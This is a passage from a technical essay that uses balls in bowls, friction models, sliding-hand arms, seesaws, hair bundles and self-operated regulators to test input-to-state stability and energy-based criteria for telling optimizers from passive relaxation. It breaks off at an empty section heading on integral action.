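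Both numbers depend on the 3 N limit on the disturbance. Allowing stronger disturbances enlarges the region in which the ball may end up and shrinks the region from which it may safely start. The two boundaries meet 1.7 m out when the disturbance can reach 4.6 N, and above that no starting point is safe. Colonius and Kliemann prove, under some technical assumptions, that attractors are generally lost in this way. They study regions within which disturbances can steer the state from any point to close to any other. These regions grow with the permitted disturbance, and the attractor disappears when it merges with a region from which disturbances can also steer the system away permanently.

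A push weaker than the wall's maximum restoring force can drive a heavy ball out of a bowl. In the cycloid bowl, where the restoring force is 4x up to the edge at 2.45 m, a push that builds up slowly must exceed 9.8 N to move the 1 kg ball over the edge. If the push starts suddenly while the ball is at rest at the bottom, the ball overshoots its new resting point by 44%, so a steady push of about 6.8 N is enough. A 4 N push that reverses each time the ball changes direction drives it over the edge on the fourth swing.

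If the ground outside has hollows of its own, the ball has several places to rest, and the classical definition doesn't apply. Forni and Angeli explain in *The ISS approach to the stability and robustness properties of nonautonomous systems* that the classical definition requires the target to be stable and to attract every starting state, and a target made of several separate pieces can't do both. The wider definition they survey requires the final distance to the nearest resting state to be limited by the size of the disturbance. It also rules out systems that could travel round a cycle of resting states without any disturbance. A ball with viscous friction in a landscape of two valleys and ever steeper outer walls meets this definition.

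But a gust can knock that ball from the left valley into the right one, where it stays once the air is still. The wider definition guarantees that the ball ends up near a resting state, but not which one. This kind of robustness therefore doesn't support the claim that the ball was "trying" to reach the left valley.

### Dry friction

Viscous friction vanishes as the ball slows down, but dry friction, the kind between two solid surfaces, does not. In the usual idealization, due to Coulomb, dry friction opposes motion with a constant force f, and it holds a body at rest with whatever force up to f is needed.

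Butikov's *Spring Pendulum with Dry and Viscous Damping* analyses a flywheel on a spiral spring, like the balance wheel of a mechanical watch. The equations are those of the heavy ball with dry friction added. Friction can hold the body wherever the spring force is weaker than f, so the body can rest anywhere within f/k of the centre, a range called the dead zone. Under dry friction alone, each swing is shorter than the one before by a fixed amount, 2f/k, instead of a fixed proportion, and the motion stops after a finite number of swings.

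With k = 4 N/m and f = 1 N, the dead zone extends 0.25 m to either side of the bottom, and each half-swing falls short of the last by 0.5 m. A 1 kg ball released at 2.9 m on the right turns round at 2.4 m on the left, then at 1.9 m on the right, and after six half-swings it stops 0.1 m to the left of the bottom. Released at 3.1 m, it stops 0.1 m to the right. A ball that stopped at the edge of the dead zone would permanently keep 0.125 J of potential energy. Butikov notes that the needle of a moving-coil meter sticks in the same way, which produces random errors in the meter's readings.

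So this ball doesn't reliably reach the bottom even when nothing disturbs it. It therefore isn't ISS with respect to the bottom, because ISS would require the error to shrink to zero in the absence of a disturbance. The target could instead be the whole dead zone, which works well under a steady wind. If the ball is at rest at the bottom, a wind of 0.9 N doesn't move it, whereas the ball with viscous friction would settle 0.225 m away. A steady push of any strength F leaves the ball at rest within (F + f)/k of the bottom.

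A rhythmic push defeats this ball, and an energy count shows why. Suppose that the ball swings with amplitude A at its natural frequency, and that a force with peak F₀ varies sinusoidally in step with its velocity. Over one full cycle the force supplies the energy πF₀A. The ball covers a distance of 4A in that time, so dry friction removes 4fA. Both amounts are proportional to A, so if the force supplies more than friction removes at one amplitude, it does so at every amplitude. The swings grow without limit once

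F₀ > 4f/π

or about 1.27f. Butikov likewise finds that at resonance the amplitude grows without limit above a threshold.

For f = 1 N and F₀ = 2 N, the amplitude grows by (πF₀ − 4f)/k, about 0.57 m, each cycle, and after ten minutes the ball swings about 110 m to either side. A force that always pushes at full strength in the direction of motion only has to exceed f to build up the swings. No force that stays at or below f can do so, because friction removes at least as much energy as the force supplies whenever the ball moves.

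This failure occurs because the friction force does not increase with speed. The bowl is not the cause, since here it gets steeper without limit. Viscous friction would remove energy πcωA² per cycle, where ω is the frequency in radians per second. This loss grows with the square of the amplitude, so it equals the energy supplied at A = F₀/(cω), and the swings stop growing there.

Adding any viscous friction to the dry friction therefore makes the motion bounded again. (Butikov credits Den Hartog with first solving the case of steady sliding under both kinds of friction, in 1930.) The dry friction never exceeds f, so we can count it as part of the disturbance. With c = 1, the worst final error is then at most 0.65 m per newton of sup|d| + f. The error no longer goes to zero with the disturbance, and Forni and Angeli, in their overview, call a bound with such a leftover constant a practical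 gain.

Real oscillators usually have some resistance that grows with speed, so unlimited growth is a feature of the ideal model, though the model is still useful. In *Forced Vibrations of the System with Two Degrees of Freedom*, Sawaragi, Fujii and Okada (1959) applied constant friction to two masses hanging from springs and reported close agreement between their analysis and some experiments.

Whether the ball with dry friction is more robust than the viscous ball depends on the disturbance. In a steady wind of 0.9 N, the ball with dry friction does better because it doesn't move. Under a well-timed push of 2 N, its displacement has no bound, while the viscous ball stays within 1.3 m.

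### An arm with a sliding hand

The robot arms of Nunes and colleagues had rotating joints only. An arm whose hand can slide in and out along it behaves differently, because its moment of inertia, the rotational counterpart of mass, grows without limit as the hand moves out. Angeli, Sontag and Wang studied such an arm in 2000, and the University of Illinois lists it, with numbers, as a case study in input-to-state stability. If θ is the angle of the arm, ω its speed of rotation and r the distance of the hand from the pivot, then

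(1 + r²) ω' = −2rr'ω − 2(θ − 2) − 2ω

r'' = rω² − (r − 1) − r'

A linear spring pulls the arm towards an angle of 2 radians, another pulls the hand towards a distance of 1 m, and each motion has viscous friction. Each would be a standard damped oscillator on its own, but the remaining two terms couple them. The term rω² is the centrifugal effect, which pushes the hand outward when the arm turns. The term −2rr'ω slows the rotation as the hand moves out, just as a spinning skater slows when she extends her arms. The two terms cancel in the energy balance, so the coupling neither creates nor removes energy and the arm is passive.

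Angeli, Sontag and Wang present this arm as a damped system that a bounded input can drive to unbounded motion. A steady torque isn't enough, because the rotational spring winds up until it balances the torque. The mechanism is easier to follow in a simpler machine, which we get by removing the rotational spring and letting the arm turn freely, like a turntable with a weight on a radial spring. It still has friction in both motions, and if nothing disturbs it the arm stops turning and the hand returns to 1 m. Now apply a steady torque τ. The equations become

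(1 + r²) ω' = −2rr'ω − 2ω + τ

r'' = rω² − (r − 1) − r'

If the motion settles, friction balances the torque, so ω = τ/2, and the spring balances the centrifugal force, so r = 1/(1 − ω²). A torque of 1 N·m moves the hand to 1.33 m, and 1.9 N·m moves it to more than 10 m. At 2 N·m the formula gives no finite radius.

At a given angular speed, the centrifugal force is proportional to r. Far out, the pull of a linear spring is also proportional to r. At 1 radian per second, both forces increase by the same amount per metre, and above this speed the spring can't hold the hand at any distance.

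Suppose the torque is 3 N·m. With the hand fixed, the arm would settle at 1.5 radians per second, which is too fast for the spring to hold the hand in place, so the hand moves out and the growing moment of inertia slows the arm. If the arm slows much below 1 radian per second, the spring pulls the hand in and the arm speeds up again. The speed therefore stays close to 1, where friction cancels only 2 N·m of the torque. The remaining 1 N·m steadily increases the angular momentum (1 + r²)ω, and with ω near 1, r² grows by about 1 m² every second. After an hour the hand is about 60 m from the pivot and still moving out.

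The friction here is viscous, but it stops growing once the speed does, so it no longer limits the energy, much as dry friction did not. While the torque lasts, it supplies 3 W and only about 2 W is lost, so the energy keeps growing.

The turntable fails Angeli's 1999 condition in *Input-to-state stability of PD-controlled robotic systems* because it lacks detectability. Its energy E does satisfy the inequality that the condition requires, E' ≤ −ω² − r'² + τ²/4, with the two speeds as the output. But the hand can be any distance out while it hardly moves and the arm turns at only 1 radian per second, so modest speeds don't imply that the hand is near its target.

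A stronger spring fixes this. If its force is (r − 1) + (r − 1)³ newtons, then at any fixed rotation speed it exceeds the centrifugal force once the hand is far enough out. The hand can therefore stay far out only if the arm rotates fast, which produces heavy friction. Under 3 N·m the arm now turns at 1.5 radians per second and the hand settles at about 2.6 m. Bounded speeds again imply a bounded distance, so the condition applies and the turntable is input-to-state stable. The restoring force has to outgrow any opposing force the motion can produce. Growing without limit is not enough in general, since the linear spring's force also did that.

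*The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior* (Sontag, 2021) states that systems connected in series are ISS as a whole if each is ISS with respect to what drives it. A feedback loop of ISS systems is also ISS if the feedback is weak enough. The turntable fails the series condition. Its hand is ISS with respect to a force applied directly to it, but not with respect to the speed of rotation, because a constant speed above 1 throws it out permanently.

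For a theory of optimizers, this means that a system can lack robustness even when each of its parts is robust. The rotation can be described as "seeking" rest and the hand as "seeking" its target position, and each description passes its own test when the other motion is held still. But when both can move, a steady torque that the arm would easily withstand with the hand fixed makes the system's motion grow without bound.

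### What damping does guarantee

All the runaway cases so far needed a disturbance that kept going. A disturbance whose total is finite has a limited effect. If a ball's potential energy is never negative, its kinetic energy can't exceed its total energy E, so its speed is at most w = √(2E/m), the speed it would have if all its energy were kinetic. The disturbance adds energy at a rate of at most |v||d|, so w can rise no faster than |d|/m. Pushes totaling 3 N·s, whatever their timing, can therefore add at most 3 m/s to w for a 1 kg ball. If the standard ball starts at rest at the bottom, they can give it at most 4.5 J, enough to reach 1.5 m up the side.

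Integral input-to-state stability (iISS) combines a bound of this kind with convergence in the absence of disturbances. Forni and Angeli, in *Characterizations of Integral Input-to-State Stability for systems with multiple invariant sets*, give the classical definition as

α(|x(t)|) ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + ∫₀ᵗ γ(|d(s)|) ds

Here β is a decay function as before, and α and γ are increasing functions that are zero at zero, with α unbounded. The last term accumulates the disturbance over time, whereas the ISS estimate uses its peak. Every ISS system is iISS, but some iISS systems are not ISS. Sontag calls this surprising, because an estimate that accumulates both the state and the disturbance is equivalent to ISS. The notion is weaker only when the accumulated disturbance bounds the current state.

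Angeli, Sontag and Wang (1999), in *Further Equivalences and Semiglobal Versions of Integral Input to State Stability*, and later Forni and Angeli, also split the property into two conditions. The undisturbed system must be stable and converge, and the state must remain bounded under any disturbance whose total, weighted by a suitable function of its size, is finite. For the ball, the calculation with w proves boundedness without using friction, but convergence requires friction.

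The characterization that Angeli, Sontag and Wang published in 2000, which Forni and Angeli extend to systems with several resting states, shows how little friction is needed. A system is iISS exactly when one can find an output y and a non-negative function V of the state, growing without limit in every direction, for which two conditions hold. The first is a dissipation inequality of the same form as in Angeli's condition for ISS,

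V' ≤ −α(|y|) + σ(|d|)

in which α(|y|) is positive whenever y is not zero but needn't grow. The second is weak zero-detectability: if y stays at exactly zero while nothing disturbs the system, the state has to approach equilibrium.

Angeli's condition requires small outputs to imply a small state, whereas here one needs to check only outputs that are exactly zero. The turntable with its linear spring fails Angeli's condition but meets this weaker one, because r must equal 1 when the arm isn't turning and the hand isn't moving. The turntable is therefore iISS.

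For a ball with viscous friction, the energy and the velocity again serve as V and y. If the friction levels off or weakens at high speed, the energy no longer works as V, because the supply vd grows with speed and can exceed any bound that depends only on d. Forni and Angeli therefore use V = ln(1 + E). Its rate of change is E'/(1 + E), so the disturbance contributes vd/(1 + E), which for m = 1 is never more than 0.71|d|, however fast the ball moves.

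A mechanical system with smoothly varying forces is therefore iISS if its energy grows without limit in every direction of the state, friction removes energy whenever anything moves, and the system can't stay motionless away from its equilibrium. The ball in a bowl that gets no steeper than 5 N meets these conditions, but the ball in the bowl with a rim doesn't, because its energy doesn't keep growing. A ball with dry friction fails the last condition, although the limit on w still applies to it.

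A system that converges when undisturbed can still diverge under a bounded disturbance. Sontag's example is x' = −x + (x² + 1)d, which returns to zero exponentially fast when d = 0. A disturbance of 1/√(2t + 2), which decays to zero, can drive x along √(2t + 2), which grows without bound, and a constant disturbance of 1 sends x to infinity in finite time. This system isn't even iISS. The disturbance is multiplied by x² + 1, so when x is large its effect grows faster than the −x term that pulls the system back. In the mechanical examples, passivity rules out this finite-time blow-up because a disturbance can supply energy no faster than its force times the velocity.

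An iISS system returns to equilibrium after any disturbance whose suitably weighted total is finite. A wind of 0.01 N that never stops has an infinite total, so the iISS bound eventually allows any distance from equilibrium. In the opening example, iISS covers shoves, and ISS covers winds as well. If a system is an optimizer because it survives shoves, which make up most of Flint's perturbations, then friction, unlimited energy and a single place to rest are enough, and the robustness clause excludes very little of what people want to call passive relaxation.

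Some iISS systems can withstand lasting disturbances if the disturbances are weak. Forni and Angeli discuss Strong iISS, which is iISS plus a bounded final error for all disturbances below some threshold. The viscous ball in the bowl whose restoring force levels off at 5 N has this property, because any force that peaks below 5 N leaves a bounded final error.

Their example of an iISS system without it is a pendulum with friction bω/(1 + ω²), where ω is again the speed of rotation. With b = 1, friction is strongest at 1 radian per second, where it decelerates the pendulum at 0.5 radians per second squared. At 100 radians per second, the deceleration is only 0.01. A lasting push that adds 0.02 radians per second squared in the direction of rotation leaves a pendulum that was hanging at rest slightly tilted. If the pendulum is already spinning at 100 radians per second, the same push speeds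 it up, the friction weakens further, and the speed grows without limit. Without a push, the pendulum eventually stops from any speed, but Forni and Angeli prove that any lasting push in the direction of rotation, however weak, makes it speed up without limit if it starts fast enough.

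## Work against disturbances and where its energy comes from

The sensor and motor on the flat table hold the light ball exactly as well as the bowl does, but the motor needs a power supply and the bowl doesn't. This suggests a first way to tell an optimizer from passive relaxation. An optimizer would resist disturbances with energy of its own, while passive relaxation would use only the energy the disturbance put in.

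### Active and passive behaviour

The idea goes back at least to the beginnings of cybernetics. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) divide all behaviour into active and passive. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy in its output, and passive if all of that energy comes from the immediate input, as with a thrown stone. An active object may have received its energy from outside, as long as it stored the energy and the input does not power the output directly.

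They classify purposeful behaviour as a branch of active behaviour, so a source of energy is necessary for purpose, but they did not think it was enough. Active behaviour is purposeful only if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition. A clock runs in an orderly way but approaches no such condition, and a roulette wheel is built to have none, while a torpedo that seeks its target does have one. They add that purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, meaning signals from the goal that correct the object's course.

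An example from Rosenblueth and his co-authors casts doubt on their view that only active behaviour can be purposeful. They class a bird's soaring flight as passive because the energy the bird controls stays outside it. But a vulture circling in a column of warm air turns back whenever it drifts towards the edge, and it does so in order to stay up. It spends a little energy on tilting its wings, but that energy doesn't lift it. Their view implies that this circling has no purpose, even though the torpedo's course has one. They concede that each of their divisions picks out one feature arbitrarily and that other classifications are possible.

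The ball is also hard to classify as active or passive. After a shove, it rolls back using potential energy that the shove just gave it. It is passive if the shove counts as the immediate input, and active if the bowl counts as an energy store. The definition does not specify how long something must hold energy to count as a store. A clock spring holds the energy from winding for a week, while the bowl holds the energy from a shove for about a second.

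### A bystander at a seesaw

William Powers founded perceptual control theory, an approach to psychology that treats behaviour as the control of what an organism perceives. His *Perceptual Control Theory at 40* (1994) gives the energy criterion a stricter form. In its example, a heavy child and a light child sit on a seesaw, with the heavy child on the ground. A bystander pushes down hard on the light child's end, then eases off as the heavy child rises, until the board is level.

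Powers distinguishes the bystander from an ordinary machine in two ways. The energy for the push comes from meals eaten over the last few days, a store independent of the seesaw. The bystander also senses the board's angle from reflected light, which exerts no measurable force on the board when it is intercepted, whereas in an ordinary mechanical link, if A pushes on B, B pushes back equally hard. The bystander's nerves and muscles amplify this signal of negligible energy into a force comparable to a child's weight, so the board's angle can control that force without being disturbed by the sensing.

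Powers contrasts the bystander with a purely mechanical device in which a cable drags a weight along the board towards the light child's end whenever the heavy child's end goes down. He classes such devices with perpetual motion machines and holds that they all fail because nobody can get more out of a physical system than went in.

Suppose the children weigh 40 kg and 25 kg, each sits 1.5 m from the pivot, and the heavy child's seat is half a metre below level when it touches the ground. Raising the heavy child to level while the light child comes down takes 15 × 9.8 × 0.5, or about 74 J. If the board started level, the heavy child's descent released the same 74 J. A linkage could store at most that much, and friction would dissipate some of it, so the descent can't supply all the energy for the return.

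But the linkage still resists the tilt, because the weight has to climb the board as the board tilts, which makes the device a kind of spring. If a 50 kg weight moves 2.6 cm along the board for every degree of tilt, and we ignore friction, the board comes to rest about 9° from level. Without the weight, it would tilt by 19° and the heavy child would be on the ground. The linkage therefore limits the error without removing it, as the bowl does for the ball in a steady wind. Powers is right that it can't bring the board back to level, but wrong if he means that a mechanical linkage is no use against disturbances.

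### The ledger of a pushed ball

The same energy accounting is simpler for the ball. Suppose a steady 2 N push begins while the ball is at rest at the bottom of the standard bowl. The ball comes to rest 0.5 m out, so the push has done 2 × 0.5 = 1 J of work. The ball's potential energy is now ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 0.5 J, and friction has turned the other 0.5 J into heat. When the push stops, the ball returns to the bottom and friction turns the stored 0.5 J into heat as well.

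| Stage | Work done by the push (J) | Change in stored energy (J) | Heat (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving out to 0.5 m | 1 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Resting at 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Returning after the push | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These figures are the same for the light ball and the 1 kg ball and don't depend on the amount of friction. If the push builds up slowly instead of starting at full strength, it does only half a joule of work on the way out, and almost none of it is lost. In either case, any energy the bowl supplies came from the push.

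When the sensor and motor replace the bowl, the motor's force opposes the ball's outward motion, so the motor absorbs half a joule. It delivers half a joule on the way back, so the energy transfers are the same as with the bowl.

The difference is inside the motor, which may turn the half-joule it receives into heat and draw the half-joule it supplies from a battery. A motor that recharged its battery while the ball moved out, as an electric car's motor does during braking, could in principle give back the energy it had received. Whether the motor acts "with its own energy" therefore depends on its wiring, which does not affect the ball's motion.

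### How much energy can anyone take out?

Control theory has an exact concept that can stand in for "energy of its own". The available storage of a system in a given state is the most energy that anyone can extract through its port, starting from that state. For the ball it is

Sₐ(state) = sup ( −∫₀ᵀ v d dt )

where sup means the least upper bound over all forces d and all durations T. The integral is the work done on the ball, so its negative is the energy taken out.

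The available storage of a passive system is finite in every state. For any storage function S, the dissipation inequality limits the energy extracted between the start and time T to at most S(start) − S(T), which is no more than S(start) because S is never negative. Conversely, if the available storage is finite everywhere, it is itself a storage function, so the system is passive. Willems came to prefer boundedness of this kind as the definition of a dissipative system because it doesn't require specifying the system's internal state in advance. He also defines the required supply, the least energy needed to bring the system from equilibrium to a given state. Under mild conditions, every storage function that is zero at equilibrium lies between the available storage and the required supply.

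For the heavy ball, these two bounds coincide. If the ball is at rest half a metre up the side, lowering it very slowly extracts almost all of its 0.5 J, because viscous friction is tiny at low speed. If the ball is moving, stopping it abruptly extracts almost all of its kinetic energy, because friction has little time to dissipate it. The available storage is therefore the mechanical energy E. Getting the ball into that state also takes at least E, so mechanical energy is its only storage function, up to an added constant.

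We can make the criterion exact by saying that a system has energy of its own if its available storage is positive while it rests undisturbed at its target. By this definition, the ball at the bottom of the bowl has no energy of its own, but a set mousetrap does.

This version gives the wrong answer for the motor with a full battery. Because the motor imitates a spring, pushing and pulling the ball, starting from the mark, cannot extract any net energy. The available storage at this port is therefore zero, as it is for the bowl, regardless of the battery. To account for the battery's energy, one must include a second port, through which the power supply feeds the motor.

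A robot that can do 10,000 J of work before its battery runs out has finite available storage, so it is passive in the control-theory sense, with the battery's charge as part of its state. The same is true of Powers' bystander, who has only a few days' meals to draw on. Such a system counts as non-passive only if its energy supply lies outside the system boundary and the analysis leaves out the incoming energy. "Passive" means something different in the 1943 classification, where a wound clock is not passive even though it is passive in control theory.

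### Holding without working, and working without holding

A table under a 1 kg book pushes upwards with 9.8 N, and if someone leans on the book, the table pushes harder. A force does work only if something moves, so the table does none in either case, apart from a minute amount as its top bends and springs back. Similarly, once the seesaw is level, the bystander holds it there with a steady push of about 147 N and does no mechanical work. The bystander's muscles burn fuel to keep up the force, but a 15 kg sack on the light child's seat would hold the board level without using any. So a system can resist a disturbance indefinitely without spending energy, and the amount of energy it spends doesn't measure how well it resists.

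A fire, by contrast, releases plenty of energy but spreads wherever fuel and wind take it. A candle flame is a harder case because it has a steady shape. When a puff of air bends it, it soon returns to its former height, powered by the wax it burns. It meets the loose description of an optimizer and has a power supply, yet few people would say that it acts to keep its shape. Requiring an energy source as well as robust convergence therefore doesn't seem to pick out the systems people had in mind.

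Self-excited oscillators, which turn a steady supply of energy into a rhythm, are further from passive than either. In a standard model due to van der Pol, friction is negative near the centre. If we replace the friction force −v on the 1 kg ball with (1 − x²)v newtons, the new force drives the ball while it is within a metre of the bottom and brakes it further out. After the slightest nudge, the ball builds up to a swing of about 2 m on either side and keeps swinging. If we attach a load with a drag of 0.5 N·s/m, the swing shrinks to about 1.4 m and the ball delivers about 2 W to the load for as long as we leave it attached. So the ball's available storage is infinite, but it doesn't approach any position.

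If we called the swing itself the target because the ball returns to it after a shove, we would have to treat whatever a stable system ends up doing as its goal, and the billiard table would also count as an optimizer.

### Measuring activity in the ear of a bullfrog

Biologists have tested whether hair bundles in the inner ear use their own energy to oscillate. These bundles are tufts of fine rods on the ear's sensory cells, called hair cells, and they bend when a vibration reaches them. In the bullfrog, many of them swing back and forth with nothing pushing them.

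The swinging alone doesn't prove that the cell powers it, because heat makes everything jitter. At room temperature, even the ball in the standard bowl shakes by about 0.03 nanometres (nm). A hair bundle is far less stiff. Its stiffness is about a thousandth of a newton per metre when it is displaced a long way, and heat would shake a spring of that stiffness by about 2 nm. The measured swings are larger, but bundles become much softer near their resting position, and heat alone could cause large swings in a soft enough spring.

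Martin, Hudspeth and Jülicher (2001), in *Comparison of a hair bundle's spontaneous oscillations with its response*, settled the matter with a general result of physics, the fluctuation-dissipation theorem. In a system at thermal equilibrium, the size of the jitter at each frequency fixes how much energy the system absorbs from a weak push at that frequency:

C(ω) = 2k_BT χ''(ω)/ω

Here C is the strength of the spontaneous motion at frequency ω, χ'' is the part of the response that absorbs energy from the push, T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. The theorem assumes only that the system is in equilibrium, whatever its mechanism. If the two sides of the equation differ, something in the system is consuming energy.

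They attached a glass fibre, 0.1 mm long and 0.0005 mm thick, to the tip of a bundle and tracked its position to within about 1 nm. With the base of the fibre held still, one bundle oscillated at about 8 cycles per second with a root-mean-square size of 28 nm. They then moved the base back and forth at a range of frequencies, typically by 15 nm or less, and recorded the response.

From the two recordings they calculated an effective temperature, the temperature at which the theorem would hold. In a passive system it equals the real temperature at every frequency. For the oscillating bundle it was about four times the real temperature at the highest frequencies tested, and near 8 cycles per second it diverged and changed sign. Below that frequency the bundle did net work on the fibre. The ball in the bowl can't do net work on a sinusoidal push once its swings have settled, because friction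 then takes energy from the push in every cycle. A second bundle, used as a control, didn't oscillate noticeably, and its effective temperature stayed close to the real one throughout.

Martin and colleagues estimated that the active bundle was almost ten times as easy to move as the passive one, so its energy was not making it resist outside forces. This sensitivity presumably helps the animal detect faint vibrations. Even a careful demonstration that a system works on its own energy therefore leaves open whether the system uses that energy to oppose disturbances or to amplify them.

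Later work looked for activity without pushing the bundle. At equilibrium, a recording of the motion has the same statistics played forwards or backwards. *Arrow of Time in Active Fluctuations* (Roldán, Barral and colleagues, 2018) measured the difference between the two directions in 182 oscillating bundles and converted it into a lower bound on how fast each one produces entropy. The bound averaged about 3k_B per second, and it fell to zero in long recordings of bundles stopped by the drug gentamicin. But the method can miss most of the activity. For one bundle the bound was only 0.19k_B per cycle, which corresponds to far less heat than the roughly 10k_BT per cycle that each hair cell in a lizard's ear is thought to put into the sounds the ear emits.

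Thipmaungprom, Saliekh and colleagues (2025), in *Active energy harvesting and work transduction by hair-cell bundles*, cite a dissipation of at least about 100k_BT per cycle, roughly the energy from ten molecules of the cell's fuel, ATP. They fitted a model to recordings of four bundles and simulated the effect of an outside vibration. In the simulations, a weak vibration slightly below the bundle's natural frequency gained energy from the cell, while a stronger one near that frequency lost energy to it. In some conditions, more than 80% of the supplied power passed between the vibration and the cell. These are predictions, since nobody applied the vibrations to the four bundles. If they are right, the same bundle can supply energy to one signal and absorb it from another.

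### Regulators that live off what they regulate

A toilet cistern holds its water level with a float valve. When the level drops, the float sinks and a lever opens the inlet. As the water rises, it lifts the float, which closes the inlet. The valve has no battery or motor, and the same is true of a large class of industrial devices. Emerson's *Introduction to Regulators* distinguishes regulators, which run on energy from the system they control, from control valves, which need external power. SAMSON's *Self-operated Regulators* also explains that these devices draw their energy from the medium they control.

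A float that rises 5 cm while pressing on its lever with 5 N does a quarter of a joule of work. This shuts off a supply that, at a pressure of three atmospheres, delivers about 300 J with every litre. This is amplification of the kind Powers describes, but the float has no energy store of its own and senses the level by pressing on the water, so it does not strictly meet either of his conditions. Under the 1943 classification, it is as passive as the soaring bird. Yet it works by negative feedback from the difference between the actual level and a set level, which fits Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition of teleological behaviour.

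Luggage in the boot makes a car sag at the back, and ordinary springs leave it sagging, just as the bowl leaves the ball half a metre off centre in the wind. The Nivomat, a shock absorber from the German supplier ZF Sachs, raises the car again without a compressor. As WardsAuto describes it, each bump in the road moves the piston rod, which draws oil from a low-pressure reservoir and forces it into a high-pressure one. The pressure pushes the rod out and lifts the car until it reaches a set height, where a regulator opens a bypass. A motorcycle version reaches its level after about 300 m of riding, according to Wilbers' *How does it work?*.

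If the rear suspension carries 500 kg, raising it by 5 cm takes 245 J. Apart from what the ordinary springs give back as they extend, all of this energy comes from the bumps, so a parked car stays low. *Self-Energizing Hydropneumatic Levelling Systems* treats the work of the internal pump as a form of damping that increases with the load, so the strut lifts the car with energy that an ordinary shock absorber would turn into heat. Like the luggage, the bumps are disturbances, and the strut uses them to undo the luggage's effect. An air suspension with a compressor reaches the same height using a separate power supply, so it satisfies the energy criterion and the Nivomat doesn't, although both hold the car at a set height against a changing load.

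### Whose energy is it?

A defender of the criterion can reply that the float valve has a source of energy in the pressurized water main. This reply works if the system includes the main, but if the system is only the valve and the cistern, all the energy comes from outside it.

How we account for the strut's energy depends even more on where we draw the boundary, although the strut works the same way in every case. If we draw the boundary around the strut alone and count its exchanges with both the wheel and the car's body, the strut is passive, since it can give the body only the energy the wheel supplies. If we count only its exchange with the body, the strut seems to produce energy from nowhere. If we draw the boundary around the whole car, the energy comes from the car itself. The road doesn't move, so it does no work. The car's forward motion drives the wheels up and down over the bumps,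 and the engine maintains that motion by burning fuel.

Powers acknowledges that the energy is accounted for once the bystander is included in the physical system, and he concludes that organization, not physics, explains what the bystander does. The energy criterion, unlike Flint's definition, requires a boundary between an agent and its surroundings. We can't simply widen that boundary until it includes an energy supply, because a ball in a bowl would then have its own energy if the system included the fan that blows on it.

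So an internal energy source is not sufficient for optimization, because the candle flame has one. It isn't necessary either, if the float valve and the Nivomat count as regulators and the system boundary is drawn around the regulating device. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, looking back on early work in cybernetics, goes further and calls energy considerations "immaterial", because what went round the circuit was information.

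That goes too far, because a weaker condition separates the ball from the regulators. The condition is that the energy that undoes a disturbance's effect must come from something other than that disturbance. The bumps lift the car that the luggage pushed down, and the water main refills the cistern that someone emptied. The ball in the wind has no second source of energy. Applying this condition requires naming the disturbance, but ISS already requires that. The second source can be inside or outside the device. The candle flame also meets the condition, so the condition can't be a complete account of optimization.

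It also applies only when something has to move. Holding the ball half a metre out against the 2 N wind takes no energy. Bringing it back to the bottom while the wind still blows takes 1 J of work against the wind. Half a joule comes from the energy stored in the bowl, and the other half, plus any energy lost to friction, has to come from another source.

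## Cancelling a disturbance instead of yielding to it

In a steady 2 N wind, the ball comes to rest half a metre from the bottom, where the wind and the restoring force balance. A regulator, meaning a part of a system that senses a variable and acts to hold it at a target, would bring the ball back to the bottom while the wind was still blowing. This suggests a second way to tell an optimizer from passive relaxation, based on whether the system removes the effect of a disturbance or settles where the forces balance.

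Under a steady force F, the ball balances at a distance F/k from the bottom, which is a quarter of a metre per newton in the standard bowl. A bowl a hundred times steeper would reduce the offset in the 2 N wind to 5 mm, but no finite steepness would eliminate it.

### Adding up the error

Suppose that a sensor and a motor apply a second force to the 1 kg ball, proportional to the running total of its position over time. Engineers call this integral action. If z is the running total, the equations are

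z' = x

m v' = −cv − kx − kᵢz + d

With kᵢ = 2 N per metre-second, each second the ball spends 1 m to the right adds 2 N of force to the left.

If the ball settles under a steady force F, then z has stopped changing. Its rate of change is x, so x is zero and the ball is at the bottom. The bowl exerts no force there, so the motor alone balances the wind, with kᵢz = F. In the 2 N wind, the running total z settles at 1 metre-second. The ball first moves out to 0.62 m, swings back, and after 20 seconds is within about half a centimetre of the bottom.

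This argument doesn't depend on the values of m, c or k, or on the strength of the wind. A motor that pushed with a fixed 2 N would also cancel a 2 N wind, but it would leave the ball 0.25 m off if the wind rose to 3 N. The Nivomat strut works rather like integral action, since it pumps oil for as long as the car is too low and so brings it to the same height with any ordinary load.

The argument does assume that the ball settles, which limits kᵢ. Suppose the ball swings as x = A sin ωt. Apart from a constant, its running total is −(A/ω) cos ωt, so the motor's force is (kᵢA/ω) cos ωt. The velocity is Aω cos ωt, so the force equals the velocity times kᵢ/ω². It acts in the direction of motion, like friction with the wrong sign. The ball naturally swings at √(k/m) = 2 radians per second, where this negative friction is kᵢ/4. At kᵢ = 4 it cancels the real friction of 1 N·s/m, and the ball swings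 for ever. Above 4 the swings grow. In general the ball settles only if

kᵢ < ck/m

Even below the limit, integral action makes the ball's swings last longer and can make them larger. With kᵢ = 2, swings die away about half as fast as in the bowl alone. A one-newton sinusoidal force can make the ball swing 1.07 m to either side, up from 0.52 m, and the worst bounded force can cause a final error of about 1.36 m per newton, up from 0.65 m. The regulated ball is still input-to-state stable (ISS), with the running total as part of its state. So cancelling a disturbance is a separate property from robustness in the ISS sense, and here the system that cancels steady winds has the larger worst-case error.

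A motor with limited strength can do worse. If it can push with at most 3 N, a 5 N wind leaves the ball half a metre out, and the running total keeps growing, reaching about 30 metre-seconds after a minute. When the wind stops, the motor keeps pushing at 3 N, which holds the ball 0.75 m out on the opposite side for more than half a minute, until the total has run down. Engineers call this windup. If the wind never stops, the total grows without limit, so this regulated ball isn't ISS, although the ball in the bowl without a motor is.

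*Model-free control approach to uncertain Euler-Lagrange equations* (Park and Kim, 2023) proves ISS for robot arms under a controller with integral action, if the integral gain is small enough. But the input in the theorem combines the outside force with terms that depend on the tracking error, so the theorem alone doesn't bound the error by the outside force. If we treat the bowl and the friction as the rest of such a controller, the paper's condition allows any kᵢ below 8, even though the ball's swings grow without limit once kᵢ exceeds 4.

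### Why the integral term needs a power supply

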